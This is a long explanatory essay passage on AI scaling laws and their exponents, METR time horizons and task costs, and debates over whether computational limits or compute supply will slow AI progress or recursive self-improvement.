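To estimate how much compute each gain in performance takes, developers train a series of models of different sizes, record each one's loss, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts the loss of larger models. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

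The simplest scaling law is a power law,

L = k / C^α,

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and k and α are fitted constants. Halving the loss multiplies the compute by 2^(1/α), so everything depends on the exponent α. With α = 0.5, a halving takes 4 times the compute. With α = 0.1 it takes 1,024 times, and with α = 0.05 about a million times.

### A million times or ninety times?

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, measured an exponent of about 0.050 for compute, which means that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The paper's separate formulas for model size, batch size and number of training steps predicted an exponent of 0.054, which would lower the figure to about 380,000 times.

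This law has no floor, so enough compute would push the loss to zero. That can't be right for text, because the same words can be followed by different ones. Kaplan and colleagues also found that their formulas contradict each other far beyond the sizes they had tested, where the loss predicted from compute falls below the lowest loss that the amount of training data would allow. They expected their predictions to break down before that point.

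In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the randomness of text, and the other two terms make up the reducible loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

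Under the 6ND rule from the first section, a developer can use a fixed amount of compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. With the best split, both terms shrink as the same power of compute, with an exponent of αβ/(α + β), or about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 90 times as much compute.

Between GPT-3's compute and 90 times that amount, Hoffmann's formula predicts a slower fall in total loss than Kaplan's law does, so Hoffmann's result is not 10,000 times more optimistic. With GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations, the best split under Hoffmann's formula is about 25 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens. The loss is then 1.95, made up of a floor of 1.69 and a reducible part of 0.26. With 90 times as much compute, the reducible part halves to 0.13 and the total falls by 7%, to 1.82. Under Kaplan's law, a 7% drop would take only about four times the compute.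 Hoffmann's formula also makes it impossible to halve the total loss, since half of 1.95 is far below the floor.

Halving the whole loss, including the part due to randomness, would take a million times more compute, according to a formula that ignores that randomness. Halving only the part that a better model could remove takes 90 times more. This raises the typical probability of the right token from about 14% to 16%, while a perfect model would reach about 18%.

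### Corrections and newer fits

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their law in three ways, and the constants above come from the third. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that this third fit was wrong. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had biased the predictions. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. With the corrected exponents, about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for tokens, the exponent for compute rises to about 0.18, and halving the reducible loss takes roughly 50 times as much compute instead of 90 times.

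Kaplan and Hoffmann also disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's formulas make the model about five times larger and the training text only twice as long, whereas Hoffmann's increase both by roughly a factor of three. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites two later studies of this discrepancy, which involves Kaplan's leaving some parameters out of the count. It finds that Hoffmann's advice on the split holds up well, though the exponents for the loss are less certain.

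A fit from February 2026 shows how much depends on the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the same training runs with and without one:

| Fit | What it halves | Exponent for compute | Compute for one halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Total loss | 0.050 | 1 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022, as published | Loss above a floor of 1.69 | 0.154 | 90 times |
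| The same data, corrected in 2024 | Loss above a slightly higher floor | 0.18 | 50 times |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, no floor | Total loss | 0.044 | 7 million times |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, fitted floor | Loss above a floor of 0.99 | 0.065 | 43,000 times |

The last two rows describe the same data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) likewise warns that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. Measuring the irreducible loss directly would require a perfect model, so it has to be estimated in the same fit as the exponent.

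A single exponent may also be too simple to describe training runs of every size. When *Logarithmic-time Schedules* allows the slope to change, the exponent is about 0.115 for small runs and 0.032 for large ones. If it does fall like this, extrapolating from small runs underestimates the compute needed to improve large models.

The fitting procedure adds its own uncertainty. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the standard method tries 4,500 combinations of starting values for the five constants and keeps the best result, but the range and spacing of those values are chosen entirely by rule of thumb. Formulas that fit the existing data almost equally well can also give different predictions for larger models. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula from Hoffmann's, and on one large collection of training runs both explain over 99% of the variation. The new formula cuts the error in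 predicting larger models by about two thirds, but it barely improves the most distant predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model instead of a universal theorem, which seems right given how much the exponents vary.

### Polynomial or exponential?

People often say that AI needs exponentially more compute for each improvement. Whether this is true depends on how they count improvements. Solving the power law for compute gives

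C = (k/L)^(1/α).

With α = 0.05, compute grows as the 20th power of 1/L, which is polynomial but of very high degree. With the exponent of 0.154 for reducible loss, the degree is about 6.5.

| Reduction in loss | Compute, α = 0.05 | Compute, α = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times | 1.07 times |
| 10% | 8 times | 2 times |
| Half | 1 million times | 90 times |
| Three quarters | 10¹² times | 8,000 times |
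| Nine tenths | 10²⁰ times | 3 million times |

However, compute grows exponentially with the number of halvings, because each halving multiplies it by the same factor. The guarantee for gradient descent was likewise polynomial in 1/ε but exponential in the number of digits of accuracy.

Under a power law with an exponent of 0.154, a thousandfold increase in compute always removes about 65% of the remaining reducible loss. If the compute required instead grew exponentially with 1/L, the same increase would add only a fixed amount to 1/L, just as it added a fixed amount to the problem size in the 2ⁿ example in the first section.

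Still, polynomial growth is not reassuring when the degree is 20. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that computer scientists treat polynomial growth as manageable partly because the exponents they encounter are rarely above 3.

Ord goes further and argues that Hoffmann's results show growth faster than any polynomial, because the curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. But a floor on the loss produces the same bend. As the total loss approaches the floor, E, the compute needed for any further fixed reduction rises without limit, because little reducible loss is left. Measured by the reducible loss, the growth is still a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compared power laws with exponential curves, and in nearly every case the power laws had at most a fifth of the squared error.

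### Where the exponents might come from

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent values needed to pick out one example from the rest. Photographs of a turning wheel may each have a million pixels, but if only the wheel's angle varies, the set has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) go through the argument in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. Suppose the network has to approximate a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

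1. Divide the cube into small cubes of side s. There are N = s^(−d) of them, and we can think of N as the number of parameters.
2. In each small cube, approximate the function by a linear one. For a smooth function, the error is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴.
3. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

The exponent for parameters is therefore about 4/d, so halving the loss requires 2^(d/4) times as many parameters. That factor is 4 for d = 8, 1,024 for d = 40, and about a million for d = 80. If the training data have to grow by the same factor, compute grows by the square of that factor.

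The estimate of d for language depends on which scaling law we believe. Kaplan's curves give an exponent of about 1/13 for parameters, which implies an intrinsic dimension of about 52 and means that each halving takes about 8,000 times as many parameters. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 implies a dimension of about 12, and each halving then takes about 8 times as many.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, think the exponents have little to do with the structure of the data and come from general features of today's language models. In their account, one part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, because of the function that turns the network's final outputs into probabilities. Another falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, because the network stores more features than it has dimensions and they interfere with each other. A third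 falls in inverse proportion to depth, because the layers act like an average of many estimates. If they are right, all current language models share the same exponents, and developers should work on the coefficients instead. At an exponent of 0.154, halving the coefficient k has the same effect as using 90 times more compute.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds power laws even when models learn to predict random walks on graphs, so the pattern doesn't require anything special about language. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a data exponent of 0.5 from a model of how data are distributed. This exponent is higher than Hoffmann's 0.28, which suggests that models could learn more efficiently from data. At 0.5, halving the data term takes 4 times as much text instead of 12.

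No one has proved that any of these exponents follows from NP-hardness. Sharma and Kaplan's argument is based on the number of pieces needed to represent a function, so it would be just as valid if P = NP and we could get the best weights without any training. The measured exponents describe particular architectures and training methods, and they don't establish a minimum for every possible method. The hardness theorems don't predict that loss should fall as the 0.05th or the 0.15th power of compute.

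### The case for a wall

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Neil Thompson and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical argument to estimate how much compute better performance requires. The error of an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so reducing the error by a factor of k takes k² times as much data. If the network has to grow along with the data, it also needs k² times as many parameters, and the compute grows by a factor of k⁴. Halving the error then takes at least 16 times as much compute.

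In published results from image recognition, translation and other fields, compute had grown much faster than that as performance improved. In a later article, Thompson and colleagues estimated that it had grown with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took more than 500 times the compute. They concluded that progress along the same lines would become economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable, and that the field would need much more efficient methods.

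Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi made a similar argument about language models in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025). They concede that there is no wall in the strict sense, which would mean that more data made the model worse, but they object to how much is needed to reduce the error. Halving the error of a typical grid method for solving equations takes about 1.4 times as many grid points. Halving the error of a Monte Carlo simulation, which relies on random sampling, takes 4 times as many samples, which physicists already consider poor. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times the resources. Coveney and Succi call this unsustainable, although they don't calculate how much energy a given level of performance would take.

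Succi and colleagues argue that the irreducible loss makes the returns to scale worse, in response to critics who had said that small exponents result from ignoring it. They define an effective exponent, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes, and show that it falls towards zero as the model size N grows. If the irreducible loss is 10% of the starting loss and the underlying exponent is 1/3, the effective exponent falls to about 0.03 at N = 10⁶.

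The calculation is correct, but the effective exponent is a bad measure of efficiency because it can rank a better learner below a worse one. A much better learner, with an underlying exponent of 2, would have an effective exponent of only about 10⁻¹¹ at the same point, because it would already have learned almost everything there was to learn.

They also conclude that any dataset with an intrinsic dimension above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. This doesn't follow, because they describe 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, so the true exponent could be higher.

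*The Scaling Paradox* gives a more balanced version of the case. Ord notes that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each brought a perceptible improvement but took about 70 times more compute. In any other area of life, he writes, we would normally take the need for such multiples as a sign that an approach was not scaling successfully. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore multiplies the compute required by the same factor, so compute grows exponentially with accuracy. However, Ord doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake, because companies could afford far more compute than anyone was using in 2020, and the value of a system may rise much faster than its accuracy.

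Ord's later work raises the same worry about newer methods. Reasoning models also improve through reinforcement learning after the initial training and through longer chains of thought when they answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning must be scaled up by twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking for the same improvement, so a gain that takes 100 times more thinking would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. But the developer pays for training once and for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. Talking to 80,000 Hours, Ord contrasted the amount of computation an early version of OpenAI's o3 used on a puzzle with the less than $5 he thought a person would charge to solve it.

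A curve can flatten without having reached a fundamental limit, and *Coupled Scaling* (2026) suggests ways to find the cause. If longer training restores the old slope, the bottleneck was temporary. If a different architecture does better on the same data, the problem lay in the model's design. A true floor on loss becomes likely only when several well-chosen designs approach the same loss in tests that cover a wide range of compute.

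### Small errors over long tasks

Loss is an average over tokens, but users care about whether the model finishes the job, and a small improvement in loss can make a large difference to that. Suppose a task has many steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Steps | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
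|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| Longest task with a success rate of about 50% | 69 steps | 693 steps |

The second model scores only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, but it can handle tasks ten times as long.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Larger models carried out many more steps correctly, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. Models made more errors when the text they were working from contained their earlier errors, and increasing model size alone did not fix this. Models that reasoned before each answer did much better.

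Compounding alone doesn't remove the power law. In the example, the length of task a model can handle is inversely proportional to its error rate per step. If the error rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the task length would still take 90 times more compute. But a benchmark of short questions can hide progress, because once accuracy reaches 99%, the error rate can keep halving, and the task length doubling, without limit while the score rises by at most one percentage point.

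The error rate per step can also fall without any change in the loss. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but runs a test that catches nine out of ten of its mistakes, its final error rate is 0.1%, and it can do tasks ten times as long.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task directly. It has models attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the series up to February 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information about the latest level:

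| Model | Approximate time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updates the measurement with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

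These figures suggest that usefulness doesn't simply follow the loss. An increase from 30 seconds to 40 hours is about 12 doublings. If each had taken 90 times more compute, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations, the latest model would have needed about 10⁴⁷ operations. As we saw earlier, a year of the world's energy would power only about 6 × 10³². Most of the increase must therefore have come from something other than moving further along the same training curve. Developers have improved their algorithms and added reinforcement learning, and the models spend more compute on each task and check their own work.

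METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic supports this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, as measured by Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research.

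The time horizon is a rough measure, however. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR little to test it on. The choice of statistical method matters more when few tasks are still too hard for a model. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The broad trend is more reliable than the individual values. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, the results mostly stayed within the earlier confidence intervals.

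The success rate matters even more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes Ord's proposal that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need, as in the multiplication example but with minutes in place of steps. Under that rule, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The reported 27 minutes is much lower, so a constant failure rate is too simple, at least for this model. Some short tasks are harder for it than some long ones.

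Another limitation is that a computer can usually check the answers to these tasks. In the November update, METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

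Figures from inside the companies are lower too. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is far short of a work week at about the same success rate. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that at an 80% success rate, the horizon for real internal work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

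Naam also argues that the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly than METR's chart suggests. His figures support that at an 80% success rate, but growth is faster at lower rates. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete with modest reliability more than doubled in seven months.

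### The cost of each task

A chart of time horizons leaves out what each attempt costs. If a model doubles its horizon by using ten times as much compute per task, the chart shows progress, even though the model now costs more per hour of human work it replaces.

Total spending is rising. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. This doesn't necessarily mean that each task costs more, because researchers may be giving the agents more to do.

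METR has tried to compare people and AI agents on price. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR applied the measure to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

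Six AI models then tried to improve on an advanced entry, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The models could make a few cheap improvements, but beyond that, extra money produced smaller gains when spent on them than when spent on people. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and one contest can't represent research in general.

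The price of a fixed level of performance, by contrast, has fallen. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues collected the cost of running models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that the price of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They also warned that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models. The first system to reach a new level may therefore cost far more per task than its predecessor, while performance at the old level becomes cheap within a year or two.

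## Would steeply rising costs stop progress?

If each step of progress takes many times more computation than the last, progress stalls only when the supply of computation can no longer keep up. The argument that steeply rising computing requirements will stop progress therefore also needs a premise about supply. Some versions assume that the supply is fixed.

### Naam's argument about self-improvement

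Ramez Naam argued one of these versions, that self-improving AI would fade, in two guest posts for the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross in early 2014. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, praised both posts but compared the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

Naam began with chemistry, where modelling molecules was still hard even though computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s. This was because even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the problem. He supposed that designing a mind is also an N² problem, and this assumption led to the calculation in the first section, in which each AI's successor is only 70% as intelligent as its designer.

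That figure can't be right, because an AI more capable than the team that built it should do at least as well as the team did. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, adds that the AI could copy itself, which would produce a successor 100% as intelligent with very little computation.

Naam's second post contains a consistent version, in which the difficulty of creating an intelligence grows with the square of its level. Creating level 2 is therefore four times as hard as creating level 1, and an intelligence of level 1 can do it. The new intelligence has twice the research ability of the team that created it, so it can solve a problem of difficulty 8 instead of 4, which gets it to level √8, or 2.83. The next generation reaches 3.36, and the sequence levels off at 4. Naam reported that a runaway is prevented by almost any difficulty that grows faster than linearly.

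The ceiling also depends on every generation having the same computing resources. Suppose instead that resources double with each generation, and that the difficulty a designer can handle is proportional to its intelligence times its resources:

| Design difficulty | Resources | 1st AI | 2nd AI | 3rd AI | 4th AI | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of intelligence | Fixed | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | Levels off at 4 |
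| Square of intelligence | Doubling | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Keeps doubling |
| Exponential in intelligence | Fixed | 2 | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.10 | Levels off at about 3.15 |
| Exponential in intelligence | Doubling | 2 | 3.39 | 4.61 | 5.61 | Keeps rising by 0.7 or more |

The units of intelligence are arbitrary, so we can't use these numbers to predict anything about real systems. But the ceiling disappears when resources grow, even if difficulty rises exponentially. Naam's model included hardware the AI designs for itself, but left out improvements from elsewhere, such as new chips and bigger budgets.

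### The wider complexity argument

Naam's argument is one of several that computational complexity will keep AI weak. Gwern rejects every step of the general version given in the first section, which holds that hard problems keep the best agent only slightly ahead of its rivals, so it earns only slightly greater rewards, and these have small long-term effects.

He has two main replies to the premise that most real tasks are intractable. The first, covered in the section on NP-hardness, is that they rarely require exact answers to the worst cases. The second is that an agent can often change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow white lines on the floor, and a self-driving car can make up for poor vision with laser sensors. However, this only works where somebody controls the surroundings, and a drug designer, for example, can't change the laws of chemistry.

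Gwern disputes the claim that the best agent solves only slightly larger cases, pointing out that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one runs thousands of times faster because it has better code and specialized chips. An agent can also acquire more computers. Gwern claims that such increases can overcome bad scaling, but how much extra compute helps depends on the growth rate, as discussed in the first section. The claim is therefore convincing when the compute required grows as a low-degree polynomial and weak when it grows exponentially.

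The premise about rewards fails in competitions, where a small improvement can bring a large reward. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes gains a major advantage when profit margins are only a few per cent. But these rewards depend on outperforming competitors. If every shipping company adopts the same route planner, each still saves 1–2%, but none gains an advantage over the others.

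Gwern also compares animals by neuron count. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. Each added neuron seems to bring less than the one before, yet humans, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have transformed the planet. This is good evidence that adding neurons can have enormous consequences despite diminishing returns, but weaker evidence about returns to computation alone, since humans also have language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

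To show how small advantages compound, Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3,358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2,882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it wins a five-game match 99.8% of the time. The calculation assumes that the games are independent and that the gap in strength persists, but rivals in business or war can copy whatever works.

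Finally, developers can copy AI systems. A world-champion Go player takes more than 15 years to train, but developers need to train an equally strong program only once. Even AIs no better than people could change the world if there were enough of them. However, copies help most with work that can be done in parallel. A thousand copies can search a thousand parts of a puzzle at once, but they can't do the tenth step of a derivation before finishing the ninth.

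The essay also quotes Scott Aaronson, who observes that P ≠ NP would limit human brains just as much as electronic computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than ours, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. Complexity theory therefore gives no reason to expect a ceiling at the human level, though it doesn't indicate how far heuristics can exceed that level.

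Gwern's replies show that the argument doesn't prove AI must have small effects, but they don't establish that the effects will be large. He concedes that deriving limits from computing resources requires a far more detailed analysis that links resources to capability and capability to outcomes.

### Hard problems as a barrier

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, finds computational hardness reassuring about the dangers of AI. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that "intelligence" has no definition precise enough to prove theorems from, whereas a hard problem is hard for every program, however clever. He says naturally occurring hard problems will constrain a superintelligence just as they constrain people, and engineers could build further barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. He therefore opposes extreme measures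 such as a halt to AI research. Pebblebed, an investment firm, has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Adams is right that a secure cipher would resist a superintelligence. But NP-hardness alone doesn't make a problem impractical to solve, because it guarantees only that some cases are hard. Aaronson's point applies here too, because people face the same computational limits. A system could plan, persuade and write software far better than any person without solving any intractable problems. Adams says he has no exact way of translating cryptography into AI safety. He also makes a narrower demand, which doesn't depend on computational limits, that people who want drastic restrictions should offer something more rigorous than intuitions about intelligence.

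*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a LessWrong forum post, places the difficulty in creating an AI rather than in what the AI can do afterwards. Its author conjectures that finding the most intelligent program of a given length takes time exponential in that length. If so, evolution succeeded only through extraordinary luck, and engineers would have to copy the hard part of intelligence from the human brain and could improve only an easier part.

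One reader replied that an exponentially hard problem can still be manageable at the size that matters. The author agreed that human-level AI might be feasible even if the conjecture is true. Another reader objected that complexity theory describes how difficulty grows, so it is a bad analogy for reaching one fixed level of intelligence. Both replies make the answer depend on two measurable quantities, how much more resources each step needs and how fast the available resources grow.

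### How long each step takes

Suppose that each step of progress multiplies the required effective compute by f. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If the available amount grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of gᵗ in t years. The next step becomes affordable when gᵗ = f, so it takes

t = log f / log g years.

Two estimates from 2024 give a value for g. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources going into AI, estimated that the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. Multiplying 5 for compute by 3 for algorithms gives g = 15.

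The previous section gave two very different values for f. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times more compute under Hoffmann's formula, and halving the total loss takes about a million times more under Kaplan's. With g = 15, the first target takes 1.7 years to reach and the second takes 5.1 years. The second needs 11,000 times as much additional compute but takes only three times as long, because the time is proportional to the logarithm of f.

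Every later step takes the same time as the first. Exponentially rising costs, met by exponentially growing resources, give steady progress. If the resources grow more slowly, so does progress:

| Growth each year | g | Step with f = 90 | Step with f = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 15 | 1.7 years | 5.1 years |
| Compute 2×, algorithms 3× | 6 | 2.5 years | 7.7 years |
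| Compute 1.3×, algorithms 3× | 3.9 | 3.3 years | 10.2 years |
| Compute constant, algorithms 3× | 3 | 4.1 years | 12.6 years |

The third row shows roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing, since Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year.

Progress would come much closer to stopping if effective compute grew by the same amount each year instead of the same factor. Each step with f = 90 would then take 90 times as long as the one before, so after a step of two years, the next would take 180 years.

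### How long the supply of compute can grow

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. It concluded that about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's training run. It considered four limits separately:

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with data centres spread across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
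| Production of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency, the least familiar of these constraints, limits how quickly a network can be trained. The network has to process a batch of examples layer by layer before it can update its weights, and the next batch has to wait for that update. More chips can process larger batches, but beyond a certain size, larger batches barely reduce the number of updates needed. A bigger run then takes longer no matter how many chips the developer buys. Epoch AI expected power and chip supply to limit scaling before latency does.

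At f = 90, a 10,000-fold increase in compute is enough to halve the reducible loss about twice. If algorithms also improve threefold each year from 2023 to 2030, that rises to nearly four halvings. At f = 1,000,000, the same increase in compute is not quite enough for one halving without better algorithms, and enough for just over one with them.

Money may run out sooner than physical resources. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. If that growth continued, a single run would cost over a trillion dollars in 2035. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that continuing to scale after 2030 would require trillions of dollars in total AI spending, so growth in compute would slow considerably and AI progress would slow too.

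Companies can sustain higher spending for longer if their revenue grows too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd wrote that the revenue of leading AI companies seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic's growth might slow to that of the field as a whole, since it had caught up with OpenAI. He also thought the price of compute might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. A higher price makes each training run more expensive but also gives suppliers a reason to build more.

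### How reliable is the figure for algorithms?

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms could halve the required compute every 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. This uncertainty has a smaller effect on how long a step takes. If compute grows fivefold a year, a step with f = 90 takes 2.0 years at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress and 1.4 years at the fastest.

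A more serious problem is that the two factors in g may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to explain a 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Small experiments that removed important innovations one at a time accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

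An innovation of this kind helps little on a small computer, but its benefit grows with compute. If compute stopped growing, part of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too. The lower rows of the table would then be too optimistic, because they keep the gain from algorithms at 3 while compute growth slows.

Researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms. In 2025 Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker built this into a model of METR's time horizons, which grow in the model in proportion to the growth rate of compute, because a slowdown in compute also slows the search for algorithms. Under a compute projection from OpenAI, they found that a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than if the simple trend continued. The model assumes that AI systems can't speed up their own research enough to make up for the missing compute.

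### Has the slowdown begun?

Some forecasters expect slower progress well before 2030. Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons, which were growing about tenfold a year, would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Before 2024 they had grown about threefold a year.

The post's reason is that reinforcement learning started from a very small share of training compute, so developers could at first increase it much faster than their total compute. Raising the share from 1% to 50% of a run, for example, multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 50, on top of any growth in the run itself. A developer can do this only once, because the share can't exceed 100%. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute.

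This is a good reason to expect a slowdown at some point, but no slowdown had appeared in METR's figures by late 2026. The latest doubling time, about 3.6 months, still means a tenfold increase each year.

Progress also depends on what developers choose to improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, when developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. But an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on working within these limits. A single value of g can't capture this difference, since the same increase in compute seems to have improved performance more on some tasks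 than on others.

### Could AI systems speed up their own improvement?

The calculations so far take the growth of effective compute as given. But if AI systems do some of the research that produces better algorithms, each improvement could make the next one come sooner.

Such a feedback loop accelerates if AI speeds up research by more than further improvements get harder to find. Suppose doubling the efficiency of algorithms takes eight months. The resulting AI makes research s times faster, but the next doubling takes d times as much research because the easy ideas are gone. Each doubling then takes d/s times as long as the previous one.

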